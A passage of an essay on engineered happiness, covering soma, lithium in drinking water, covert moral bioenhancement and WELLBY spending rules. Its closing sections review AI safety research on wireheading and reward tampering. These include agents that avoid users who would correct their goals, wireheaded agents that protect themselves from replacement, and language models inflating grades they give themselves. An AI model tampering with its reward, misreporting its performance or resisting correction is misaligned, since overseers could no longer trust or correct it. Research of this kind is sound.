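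The seriousness of the loss depends on the drug. If everyone's moods still rose and fell within a higher range, as Pearce proposes, a wasted journey would still feel worse than a successful one, and parents would have some reason to complain. It is less clear that they would do so, because even on a bad day they might feel too good to spend an evening writing to the ministry.

Statistics are no help if the government's goal is wrong. If happiness is not the only thing worth having, the people most likely to notice are those who live under the policy and feel that something is missing, and the drug takes that feeling away. A government that is 95% sure of its goal therefore has a reason to leave people capable of dissatisfaction, in case they turn out to be right. Complete certainty makes a government more dangerous because it removes this reason.

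### Selling it, offering it, requiring it and hiding it

How much power soma gives a government depends on how people get it. If shops sell it like aspirin and the state only checks its purity, no authority controls anyone's mood. The result could still look much like the World State. Huxley thought a dictator would probably only have to make the pills available for people to take them, and noted that American doctors were already writing 48 million prescriptions for tranquillizers a year. So the objection to power largely doesn't apply to legal sale, but society could still lose much of its useful discontent. People who chose not to buy the drug would at least still complain.

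A free offer of the drug gives the government more power over people. Nobody has to accept, but people who depend on a daily ration have to worry about losing it. A government that hands out tablets at the end of a shift can withhold them from strikers. If people had a legal right to the drug and many independent clinics supplied it, most of this threat would disappear.

When the state forces people to take a drug, it decides how they will feel, but they at least know what it is doing. They can hide the tablets, go to court or vote against the policy, as long as the drug leaves them wanting to. The objection to power is strongest when the state gives the drug secretly, because people can't refuse or criticize a drug they don't know they are taking.

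### Lithium in drinking water

One real proposal is to add lithium, a mood-altering substance, to the water supply. Psychiatrists use lithium to treat bipolar disorder, and it seems to reduce suicide among people with mood disorders. Drinking water naturally contains traces of it, and *Lithium in Drinking Water as a Public Policy for Suicide Prevention* (Araya, Martínez and Barros, 2022) discusses whether governments should add more.

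The idea goes back to a 1990 comparison of 27 counties in Texas. Over ten years, counties with 70 to 160 micrograms of lithium per litre of water had 8.7 suicides a year per 100,000 people, while those with 12 micrograms or less had 14.2. Counties with levels in between had 14.8, so the suicide rate did not fall steadily as lithium rose. Two litres of the water with the most lithium contained about 0.3 milligrams, less than a five-hundredth of the smallest usual treatment dose.

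Most later studies have also compared areas, which may differ in wealth, religion or access to doctors as well as in lithium. Kawada (2022), in *Lithium in drinking water and suicide risk*, cites a pooled odds ratio of 0.54 for men, which suggests their odds of suicide were roughly half as high where the water contained more lithium. But he warns that such data can't establish an individual's risk. Araya and colleagues describe the analysis Kawada cites and another that pooled nine studies. Both found fewer suicides overall where lithium was higher, but the first found a clear link among men and the second among women, which makes a simple biological effect less plausible.

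The most thorough study found no protective effect. Knudsen and colleagues (2017), in *Lithium in Drinking Water and Incidence of Suicide*, followed Denmark's adult population of 3.7 million for up to 22 years and estimated each person's exposure. The suicide rate was 19.9 per 100,000 in the group with the least lithium and 22.3 in the group with the most. But Danish water never contained more than 31 micrograms per litre, so a benefit at higher levels remains possible. Findings from the few places with much higher levels conflict. Chile's lithium-rich Atacama region has a lower suicide rate than the rest of the country, but a study in Argentina found the highest rates in the places with the most lithium.

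Recent work has not settled whether natural lithium exposure is linked to lower suicide rates. Gonçalves, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Natural Lithium Exposure and Suicide Rate*, measured lithium in the urine of 311 people from three Portuguese regions, one of which had about six times the suicide risk of another. They found no significant difference in lithium between the regions, but they recruited people through friends and acquaintances, and the local water contained very little lithium. *History of Suicide Prevention with Lithium Treatment* (2025) counts 27 correlational studies. Thirteen found fewer suicides with more lithium, eight found this only in part, and six found no link. The review calls the significance of these results unclear, while the German review *Lithium treatment and reduction of suicide risk* (2025) reports growing evidence of a benefit.

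Araya and colleagues compare the proposal to adding fluoride to water to protect teeth. They want researchers to agree on the concentration at which suicides begin to fall, then run controlled trials in whole communities while watching for side effects. They also think each community should decide democratically. A vote would make the policy public and reversible, but not everyone would have consented to it, since residents who voted no would still have to drink the treated water or buy bottled.

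The argument from lost feedback is weak here. A government can learn from a rising suicide rate that something is wrong, but it would be monstrous to let people die to preserve that information. The government can also get some of it from unemployment and debt statistics.

The objection to an authority having this power is stronger. Some people in Texas have drunk naturally occurring lithium in their water all their lives, and nobody thinks this wrongs them. If a water company secretly added the same amount elsewhere, its customers would be outraged. Since the chemical and the dose would be the same, they must be objecting to the company's decision to add it without asking them.

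### Secret moral improvement

Some philosophers have defended compulsory treatment for a much more urgent purpose, preventing catastrophe. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that technology is making it easier for a few people to cause "ultimate harm", meaning human extinction or a world so bad that life is not worth living. They think preventing this may require drugs or other biological treatments that strengthen people's moral motives. Crutchfield (2019) argues in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* that if such treatment ought to be compulsory, governments or others should give it secretly.

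He assumes that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm. On those assumptions he treats it as a public health measure, like vaccination, and compares an open programme with a secret one. In the secret version, doctors might give it to children along with their ordinary vaccines, without telling the parents or recording it. Fewer people would escape treatment, so catastrophe would be less likely. The state would not have to fine or imprison anyone for refusing, and the rich could not buy their way out. People who would hate being treated would also avoid the distress of knowing about it.

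Crutchfield concedes that an open programme would be more transparent and might do more for trust and solidarity. He also admits that if people discovered a secret programme, they might lose so much trust that society became unstable. He still thinks the advantages of secrecy outweigh these drawbacks. But he defends only the claim that if treatment should be compulsory, it should be secret, and he acknowledges that a reader who finds secret treatment unacceptable can conclude that compulsory treatment is unacceptable too.

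Zambrano (2019) objects in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* that public health measures may restrict liberty only if the harm is specific, its mechanism is identifiable, and there is direct evidence that it is imminent. Ultimate harm meets none of these conditions. Crutchfield replies in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* that these conditions would also rule out tobacco taxes, fluoridated water and quarantine for a newly discovered disease. He seems right that the conditions are too strict.

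Zambrano's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, concerns Crutchfield's claim that people who don't know about the treatment can more easily accept their new values as their own. Zambrano imagines an evil genius who secretly makes people morally worse. By Crutchfield's reasoning, their new values would be authentic too. Crutchfield accepts this, on the grounds that everyone's mental states have outside causes. Whatever this means for authenticity, it is a serious problem for anyone who would have to trust the programme, because they couldn't tell by introspection whether a benevolent ministry or the evil genius had treated them.

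Crutchfield suggests that the programme's administrators might keep the secret better if they received the treatment themselves. The programme would then have altered the motives of the people best placed to expose anything that went wrong.

Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, argues that only an open programme leaves people able to dissent. They might be punished for refusing, but they could decide for themselves whether refusing was worth it. He adds that a secret programme would only make ultimate harm less likely, and that nobody has shown by how much. He imagines a British government disguising Covid-19 vaccines as flu jabs. Only about 3% of people in the UK were refusing the vaccine in summer 2021, so the deception would have gained little and could have badly damaged trust in vaccination. He doesn't conclude that an open programme is definitely better,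 because a large enough reduction in risk might justify secrecy.

A secret programme to make people content is much harder to defend than one that prevents extinction. But some of Crutchfield's reasoning would appeal to a happiness maximizer. If citizens forced to take soma would resent it until the drug began to work, a maximizer would have a reason to put it secretly in the water instead. The main reason to tell them the truth would be the risk of their finding out.

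### An incorruptible authority

The maximizer can reply that they too have a very good reason to deny rulers power over people's moods. Rulers are likely to abuse that power, make mistakes that nobody corrects, and cause panic when their secrets come out, all of which reduces happiness. So perhaps the greatest happiness principle itself supports a firm rule that no government may drug its citizens.

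This is a sensible argument about actual governments, but whether it rules out engineered contentment depends on how likely tyranny is and how much happiness is at stake. Suppose average happiness is 6 out of 10. A well-run drug programme would raise it to 8, but a tyrant who took over the programme would bring it down to 2. If *p* is the probability of a tyrant, the expected change is 2(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 2 − 6*p*. That is positive when *p* is below one third, so a maximizer who put the chance of tyranny at 30% would go ahead.

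The usual utilitarian case against tyranny is that it makes people miserable. That case wouldn't apply to a tyrant with a perfect drug, who could use it to keep people happy even after taking away their votes, their property and most of their leisure.

If the authority were incorruptible, never made mistakes about what would make people happy, would never withhold the drug as a punishment, and could never be replaced by anyone worse, the maximizer's reasons for distrusting power would no longer apply. The maximizer should then support giving this authority complete control over everyone's mood. Anyone who still objects has to think it is bad to live at someone else's mercy, even if that person is certain to be kind. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

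The comparison supports the objection, but not decisively. All real masters are corruptible, so intuitions about a perfectly kind one may be as unreliable as intuitions about a perfectly harmless drug. Citizens would also have no good way to check that their authority was incorruptible, especially if the drug made them trusting. That is an excellent reason not to create such an authority, but someone who favors maximizing happiness can accept it too.

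Suppose the same society had no authority controlling people's moods, the drug was on sale everywhere, nobody advertised it, and every adult freely decided to take it. The population would end up just as contented and incurious as it would under the authority. Someone who objects only to power over people's moods could warn that this society would be slow to notice its mistakes, but would have no other complaint. A reader who finds this society nearly as bad as Mond's London must be objecting to something besides the power.

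## What a cost-effectiveness rule based on life satisfaction would say about soma

No government aims only at happiness, but some economists have proposed a spending rule that would come fairly close to doing so. In *A Happy Choice* (2019), Frijters, Clark, Layard and a fourth co-author argue that wellbeing should be the goal of government and explain how a finance ministry could pursue it.

The ministry starts with a fixed budget. Its analysts estimate how much extra happiness each possible policy would produce per pound. The ministry then funds the best policy first and works down the list until the money runs out. The last policy to get funding sets a critical ratio, λ, and from then on analysts can judge each new policy separately. It qualifies if

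extra happiness ÷ net cost > λ.

The cost-effectiveness rule comes from health care, where officials compare treatments by how many years of healthy life they produce. Here, analysts would measure happiness by life satisfaction and count it in WELLBYs. They would include any later savings and expenses in the net cost. For a new regulation, they would simply add up the effects on everyone's happiness.

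HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) sets the standard value of a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, and this figure still seems to be current. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance. Reeves referred to the 2021 document and announced no new figure.

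The £13,000 is an estimate of what a WELLBY is worth, whereas λ depends on what rival policies achieve with the same money. If they produce a WELLBY for £3,000, a policy that needs £10,000 to produce one should lose out to them. Frijters and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how much wellbeing public spending buys on average.

### A drug that costs £150 a year

Suppose a drug costs £150 per person per year and raises life satisfaction by one point. It would then cost £150 per WELLBY, and at the Treasury's value for a WELLBY, the benefit would be about 87 times the cost. Giving it to 50 million adults would cost £7.5 billion a year and produce benefits worth £650 billion.

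One point is a large gain. In the estimates that Frijters and colleagues collect, going from depression to full mental health adds 0.71 points, and finding a partner adds 0.28 in Britain. But a far weaker drug would still pass. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a drug costing £150 breaks even if it adds about 0.012 points, which is what British commuters lose by driving for an hour, according to one disputed estimate. Giving people the £150 in cash would be much less cost-effective. On a common British estimate, a 1% rise in income adds 0.002 points, so an extra £150 for someone earning £30,000 would add only 0.001, at a cost of £150,000 per WELLBY.

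A gain of 0.012 points is also too small to measure in any ordinary trial. If people's answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, researchers would need more than 400,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. A slight tendency among participants to give the answer researchers hope for could easily produce a false gain of that size.

This problem already affects charities. The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative* describes a dispute over StrongMinds, which treats depression in Africa. The Happier Lives Institute estimated that StrongMinds produces about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell, which also evaluates charities, had earlier assessed it less favourably, partly because patients might be telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

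The next table changes one assumption about the £150 drug at a time. It uses a value of £13,000 per WELLBY, applies no discounting, and counts each death as a loss of 300 WELLBYs, which is forty years at a life satisfaction of 7.5.

| Assumption | Result | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain of one point | £150 per WELLBY | Yes |
| The gain halves every year | About £750 per WELLBY over ten years | Yes, but stop after year seven |
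| One point up in the first year, then 0.2 below the starting level for nine years | Net loss of 0.8 WELLBYs per person | No |
| Users work less and pay £1,000 less tax a year | £1,150 per WELLBY | Yes |
| The drug kills 1 user in 1,000 each year | About £214 per WELLBY | Yes |
| The drug kills 1 user in 250 each year | Net loss of 0.2 WELLBYs per person per year | No |

The rule would still favor funding soma if users developed ordinary tolerance, because the government could stop paying once the effect had faded. It should refuse to fund the drug if people end up worse off than they started, as heavy users of heroin do. But a one-year trial would not detect this harm and would show a gain of a full point in life satisfaction.

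Lost work matters less than one might expect, because the one-point gain may already reflect users' lower pay. If it does, subtracting their lost wages as well would count the same loss twice. The cost to everyone else is separate, and it would reverse the verdict only if it exceeded £12,850 per user per year. That might happen if most of the population stopped working, but not if people worked slightly less.

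The results for deaths are the most disturbing. At 1 death per 1,000 users, a national programme would kill 50,000 people a year and still easily pass. It would stop passing only at about 1 death per 300 users. Frijters and colleagues mention research suggesting that British people become indifferent between living and dying at a life satisfaction of around 2, not 0. If analysts used 2 as the zero point, a death would count as a loss of only 220 WELLBYs, and the rule would allow even more deaths. Governments do tolerate dangerous activities such as driving, but no medicines regulator would approve a drug this deadly for healthy people.

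These results depend on the drug working. Existing antidepressants have shown no consistent benefit in healthy volunteers, so a ministry that followed the rule today would have no good reason to hand them out to everyone.

### Whether asking for a judgement helps

Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays and how happy they felt yesterday. A drug could affect these answers differently. After four tablets of soma, Bernard could truthfully report a blissful night but would probably still say his life was going badly. A government that maximized life satisfaction would therefore have less reason to give him soma than one that maximized momentary pleasure.

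Some evidence suggests that the two measures can diverge in this way. In Britain, becoming unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points. But Frijters and colleagues report that unemployment doesn't seem to make people unhappy when researchers ask them to rate their moods over the course of a day. They call this result unlikely and count it against the method. They may be right, but they are relying on a prior conviction that losing a job is bad for people even if it doesn't show in their moods. People who object to soma rely on a similar conviction.

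Life satisfaction offers less protection against a drug that changes how people judge their lives. Take a warehouse worker who always wanted to be a musician and rates his life at 5. One drug gives him the energy to start playing again, and his rating rises to 7. Another makes him stop caring about music, and his rating also rises to 7. A third leaves him as disappointed as ever but so eager to please that he tells the interviewer 7. A survey would record each as a gain of two points.

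Analysts could probably detect the drug that changes only his answer. Frijters and colleagues defend life satisfaction data by noting that people's ratings match their friends' impressions fairly well, and that dissatisfied workers are more likely to quit. If the man's friends still found him gloomy and he kept applying for other jobs, analysts would have reason to doubt his 7. But if he had stopped caring about music, his friends would find him cheerful and he would stay at the warehouse, so these checks would correctly confirm that he was satisfied. Whether that satisfaction is worth as much as the musician's depends on conditions such as authenticity, which van der Rijt thinks will always be controversial.

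Governments can also raise the score without a drug. Frijters and colleagues concede that people can lie about their life satisfaction, and that the answers are easy to manipulate through questionnaire design and survey format. If a change to the questionnaire raised 50 million people's answers by an average of 0.1 points, ministers could claim 5 million WELLBYs, worth £65 billion, at little cost. The economists want an open process in which critics can propose better measures. That should help correct honest mistakes, but it would work less well if the officials who wanted a higher score also controlled the survey.

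Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, raises the more basic problem of what the answers are evidence of. They might show how far people have got what they want, or how good their experiences are. Adler thinks they are poor evidence of the first, partly because people have different preferences and use the scale differently. They may be better evidence of the second, but he considers it "highly controversial" that good experiences are all there is to wellbeing. The choice between these interpretations matters for soma. If Bernard took enough of it to rate his life at 9, his answer would be some evidence that he felt good and almost none that he had got what he wanted.

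### Choosing something other than happiness

People sometimes choose options that they don't expect to make them happiest, even when the choice involves no strange machine or drug. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 Americans about imaginary decisions. One was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life, though some groups answered only one of these questions.

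Among students at Cornell University, the two answers matched 83% of the time on average. Mismatches were much rarer in trivial decisions than in some important ones. These results exclude students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Decision | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 3% | 2% |
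| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |

If the mismatches were careless errors, they should have gone about equally in both directions. Only 7% of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret one. A sense of purpose, control over life, the family's happiness and social status helped explain students' choices beyond their own expected happiness. But expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. It explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised that only to 41%.

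Benjamin and colleagues leave open what the mismatches mean. Many economists would say that people's choices show what is good for them, so life satisfaction leaves something out. Some psychologists would say that experienced happiness is what is good for people, so someone who turns it down is making a mistake. On the second view, a government that gave people soma against their wishes might be correcting their mistake, as a doctor might wish to do when a patient refuses a useful treatment.

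The study only modestly supports the objection to soma. All the choices were hypothetical, and people often preferred money to their own happiness, which is not what John wanted instead. Someone who gives up happiness for their family may also be trying to maximize their family's happiness. But a preference for purpose and control over happiness is harder to explain this way, and a population on soma might have less of both.

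Commenting on *A Happy Choice* in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2019) argued that life satisfaction isn't ready to serve as the main test of policy. They judge a measure by whether it matches what people would choose for themselves if fully informed and clear-headed. Their closest approximation to such choices came from a survey of 561 medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The researchers estimated how much of one feature, such as prestige, students would give up for another, both from the students' rankings and from their predictions of how happy or satisfied they would be. The two estimates typically differed by 60% or more.

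In the 2012 study, people were consistently more likely to choose the option with more money than to expect it to make them happier. Life satisfaction may therefore undervalue money, which would lead a ministry choosing between soma and a £150 payment to overestimate the drug's advantage. The bias would have to be enormous to erase that advantage in the example, but it could change the decision about a drug that only just broke even.

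As an alternative, Benjamin and colleagues suggest an index with many parts, such as health, happiness and sense of purpose, weighted by each person's answers to questions about trade-offs. Suppose soma raised a woman's happiness by 2 points but lowered her sense of purpose by 3, and she valued a point of each equally. Her index would fall by 1. The index protects her better than a single question does, provided that researchers ask about trade-offs before she takes the drug. But someone raised on sleep-teaching might still say that purpose was worth nothing.

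The critics also worry that "fetishizing an imperfect measure could be damaging", as they think the obsession with national income has been. Frijters and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a measure can be useful without being perfect. That is reasonable for comparing bus routes with parks, where an error in the measure will probably be modest, but much less reassuring for a drug that might work by changing how people answer the life satisfaction question.

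### What would stop it in practice

Even if the £150 drug worked, a British minister could not simply order it for everyone. The manufacturer would need a licence from the medicines regulator, doctors would need their patients' consent, and human rights law would make it very hard to force the drug on healthy adults. The Treasury would also have to find £7.5 billion.

The Treasury's own procedure takes far more into account than the proposed rule. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for assessing public spending, leaves the choice of objectives to ministers. Officials must first rule out any option that fails to meet those objectives. They then compare the rest by weighing risks, effects on different groups, and costs they can't express in money, as well as the ratio of benefits to costs. A minister could therefore accept the calculation and still reject soma.

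A happiness maximizer would want to keep some of these safeguards, because licensing helps establish whether a drug works and whom it harms. But the maximizer would have no reason to insist that a drug treat an illness, and would accept far more deaths than regulators do.

Consent is less secure. Freedom affects life satisfaction, and Frijters and colleagues attribute 11% of the explained differences between countries to it. A maximizer would therefore count people's resentment at having to take a drug, but only as one loss among others. If 53% of adults accepted the £150 drug, the same share as accepted the pleasure pill in Hindriks and Douven's survey, a voluntary programme would produce 0.53 WELLBYs per adult per year. A compulsory one would produce 1, minus the average loss from being forced. A maximizer would prefer compulsion if that loss were less than 0.47 points, and the drug would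 probably reduce the resentment.

Frijters and colleagues leave the size of the budget to elected politicians, but a fixed budget would not keep out a drug as cheap as soma, which would be near the top of the list and funded first. Other services might even lose funding later. If soma relieved most depression, therapy would add fewer WELLBYs per pound than before, and some clinics would fall below the threshold λ.

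When Frijters and colleagues discuss population policy, they accept a limit on government that doesn't come from counting WELLBYs. More births could raise the total, they note, but few people "of a liberal disposition" would want the government to regulate births beyond mild incentives. They add in a footnote that citizens should to a reasonable extent agree that government exists for their combined wellbeing, and that its decisions should then depend on consequences. But people can agree to that purpose without agreeing to take a drug. If a government lets them refuse even when compulsion would produce more WELLBYs, it has given up premise 1, because it is no longer producing as much happiness as it can.

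## Artificial agents that tamper with their own reward signal

A ministry could raise its citizens' life satisfaction scores by redesigning the survey, without improving anyone's life. Engineers who train artificial agents face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and then receives a number, the reward, which should reflect how well it is doing. It learns which actions tend to bring higher rewards. In theory, its only goal is to maximize its total reward over time.

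An artificial agent designed to maximize a reward signal may do better by controlling the signal than by earning the reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a far more intelligent one could work out how to alter its own sensors so that they always register the maximum reward. It would then have no reason to play well. Computer scientists call this wireheading, after the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

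Some researchers have compared reward tampering to drugs and virtual reality. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) say that pleasure-giving drugs act directly on a person's reward, while virtual reality feeds a person's reward system false information about the world. This is close to the difference between soma and Nozick's experience machine. In a footnote to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter say that a reinforcement learning agent would enter the experience machine, while an agent with goals about the state of the world would not.

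The comparison can't show whether people ought to enter. The reinforcement learning agent enters because its designers gave it no goal except the signal, and hedonists and their critics disagree about whether people's wellbeing similarly depends on pleasure alone.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates their argument as a comparison of two expected values.

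Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but goes unused.

- If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore worth at least P.
- If the agent doesn't use the box, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. This option is therefore worth at most rP + (1 − P).

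The agent is certain to choose the box once P > rP + (1 − P). Rearranging gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. An agent that is 80% sure of the box expects a reward of at least 0.8 from using it and at most 0.6 from leaving it alone. If r is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%, but it stays below 100% for any r less than 1. An agent can usually become more certain by exploring, so a good life outside the box delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

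The calculation also favors the honest option by assuming a perfect reward of 1 in any world without a box. If the agent would average only 0.5 in such a world too, it would try the box once P passed 0.5. Either way, the agent stays out only because it doubts that the box is there, and Nozick asked his readers to set that kind of doubt aside.

Other kinds of agent use the box too. Ring and Orseau consider one that wants to reach a goal as soon as possible, with the value of success halving at every step. Suppose reaching the real goal takes ten steps, but the box could fake the sight of success in three. By their formula, the agent will use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 1 in 128. Another agent wants only to predict what it will observe next, so it programs the box to produce something predictable.

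These two agents have to replace their view of the world with a false one. The reinforcement learning agent can fake only the reward and still see everything else, so Ring and Orseau think it is less like a human drug user than the other two are.

Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It succeeds by ruling out hypotheses about the world, so it looks for observations it can't predict. It can learn nothing from watching the box's output, because it wrote the program that produces it. But Hibbard points out that this is a very specialised goal. Building an agent that only seeks knowledge doesn't solve the problem for someone who wants a robot to wash dishes.

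Ring and Orseau argue that a wireheaded agent might act to protect itself rather than become as docile as a citizen on soma. In a second version of their model, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. An agent with a constant reward of 1 cannot gain any more, but it loses all its future reward if someone replaces it. In the simple case they analyse, where the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the reward to 0, the agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. Even Huxley's docile Deltas attack John when he throws away their soma.

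### Caring about the world instead of the signal

Hibbard proposes giving agents goals about the world. The agent would first build a model of its surroundings from its observations, then use the model to judge how good things are. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from finding out how they are. He can still enjoy a film, because he knows that what he sees on the screen isn't happening.

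In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, which he values now. A hedonist has a simpler reason to refuse, since methamphetamine usually ends in misery. But Hibbard's reason would also apply to a drug that kept him blissful for life, if it made him stop caring about his wife.

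An agent of this kind resembles a woman who refuses the experience machine because she wants to rid her country of malaria. She knows that people would keep dying of it while she was in the machine, and being made to believe otherwise doesn't appeal to her. The resemblance is incomplete, though. If the agent's only goal is for malaria to disappear, it would be willing to leave the work to a result machine, an arrangement that disturbed Nozick.

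The proposal makes more work for the designer, who has to describe the goal in terms of a model that the agent hasn't built yet. Hibbard suggests identifying a person by name, address, physical description and photographs, and having the agent look for a match in its model. If there is no match, the agent fails. He supports the proposal with examples but doesn't prove that it works for agents in general.

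People can give an agent reward without defining what they want. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers want. This doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the agent can tamper with the evidence. Suppose a chess program assigns a two-thirds probability to its designers wanting it to win and a one-third probability to their wanting it to lose. It can keep the game level, which is worth 0 either way, or lose, which is worth −1 if they want a win and 1 if they want a loss. Losing has an expected value of −1/3, so it should keep the game level. But if it loses and also rigs its reward sensor to report 1, it will infer that its designers wanted a loss, so it calculates an expected value of 1 for doing both.

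Here the program changes its beliefs about what it should want to suit what is easy to get, much as Elster's fox decides the grapes are sour. Everitt and Hutter prevent this by allowing only actions for which the agent's sensors and its beliefs about its designers lead it to expect the same rewards. Rigging the sensor breaks this rule because the program would be certain of seeing a 1 while believing there is only a one-third chance that losing deserves one. In a small simulation, an ordinary agent always chose a false reward, while under most settings the rule left only undeluded options. But the theory covers only a single action, and it isn't clear how to give a realistic agent beliefs that fit together in the required way.

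Agents can also interfere with attempts to correct their goals. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid where the designer wants an agent to collect diamonds but has mistakenly set it to earn reward for rocks. The agent gets the right settings if it walks past the user, and it can change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both.

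One remedy is to have the agent judge future events by its present settings, as Hibbard judges addiction by his present values. It then gains nothing by changing its settings so that both rocks and diamonds give reward. But if it foresees that the user will change its goal, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Similarly, a Delta who judges an education by his present values would refuse it because he hates books. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent has no reason to avoid the user if it ignores possible changes to its settings when it plans, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

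Everitt and colleagues treat false observations separately. A self-driving car might find a bug in its satellite navigation that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. If its reward depends on where it believes it is, and it knows about the bug, it gets no reward for stopping. This remedy works only if the program that calculates the reward can interpret the car's beliefs correctly, and if the car's observations sometimes reveal its true position. The researchers add that none of their remedies ensures that the goal itself is good. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world could still try to make people happy by altering their brains.

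### Where the comparison with people breaks down

An artificial agent's reward is a number, like a thermostat's reading, that a program uses to choose or adjust behaviour. It need not feel like anything. If nobody feels the reward, holding it at 1 produces no happiness, and a happiness maximizer would have no reason to build millions of wireheaded computers.

Researchers have begun looking for something like pleasure in language models. Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models to navigate a maze where some squares earned reward and others punishment. The models' internal activity patterns for reward and punishment also tracked success and failure on unrelated problems, and strengthening the punishment pattern produced negative self-reports. The patterns seem to have existed before the maze training,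 which suggests that the training made use of a general estimate of how well things were going.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes what the researchers call "AI drugs", which are text and images that models strongly prefer. The researchers developed them using models' repeated choices between pairs of options. One such text mentions warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived tests, models chose the preferred text over saving a human life. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that when models could choose repeatedly, they came to pick the option with the "drug" most of the time. Promises of more also made them more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

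This looks like addiction, but it may only show that the models have consistent preferences, or that they have learned how a person in that position would talk. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whom Gioino quotes, says it is unclear whether such a system expresses actual feelings or plays a character. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews this research and concludes that important features of pleasure and displeasure remain untested. For example, pleasure should make an agent seek more of whatever causes it, but few of the experiments test that directly. A system could also register success without enjoying it. Williams sets aside the question of whether any of these states are conscious.

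The comparison also breaks down over what counts as a failure. Ring and Orseau write of an agent that takes over its own reward, "From the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job". Everitt and colleagues define tampering by what the user intended, for example that the agent won't step on the squares that change its settings. If the designer had put those squares there for the agent to use, stepping on them would be good behaviour.

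People have no designer whose intentions settle how they should live. Pleasure may have evolved because it led people to eat and reproduce, but couples who use contraception enjoy sex without reproducing, and few people consider this a malfunction. A person on soma has gone wrong only if their life is bad for them or falls short of something they have reason to care about. We can't infer either from the fact that engineers don't want their chess program to fake its victories.

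### Language models that grade themselves

Companies increasingly use language models to judge the output of language models. Some models judge their own output, which gives them some influence over their rewards. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first released in November 2025, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a model has complete control over its reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples.

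The study compared three arrangements. In the first, an external score determined the model's reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward. In terms of the delusion box, the third arrangement sets P at 1, so self-deception yields more reward than honest work whenever honest work would earn less than the maximum.

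When Llama's grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its actual score was about 0.05. With external scoring, both were about 0.20. The researchers also measured inflation, the average grade minus the average actual score, where 0 would mean accurate grading. Inflation for summaries was about 0.92 when grades counted and 0.55 when they didn't, so the best estimate is that control over the reward added 0.37 to inflation.

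The 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the external score measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly. On reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 when grades counted and close to zero or negative when they didn't. Models that controlled their reward didn't always do the task badly, either. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right.

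Training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely, so a model that happens to give itself a high grade will do so more often. This is enough to produce the behaviour that the delusion box predicts, without an agent that wants reward and plans to get it. These results therefore don't show that either model understood the arrangement and decided to cheat.

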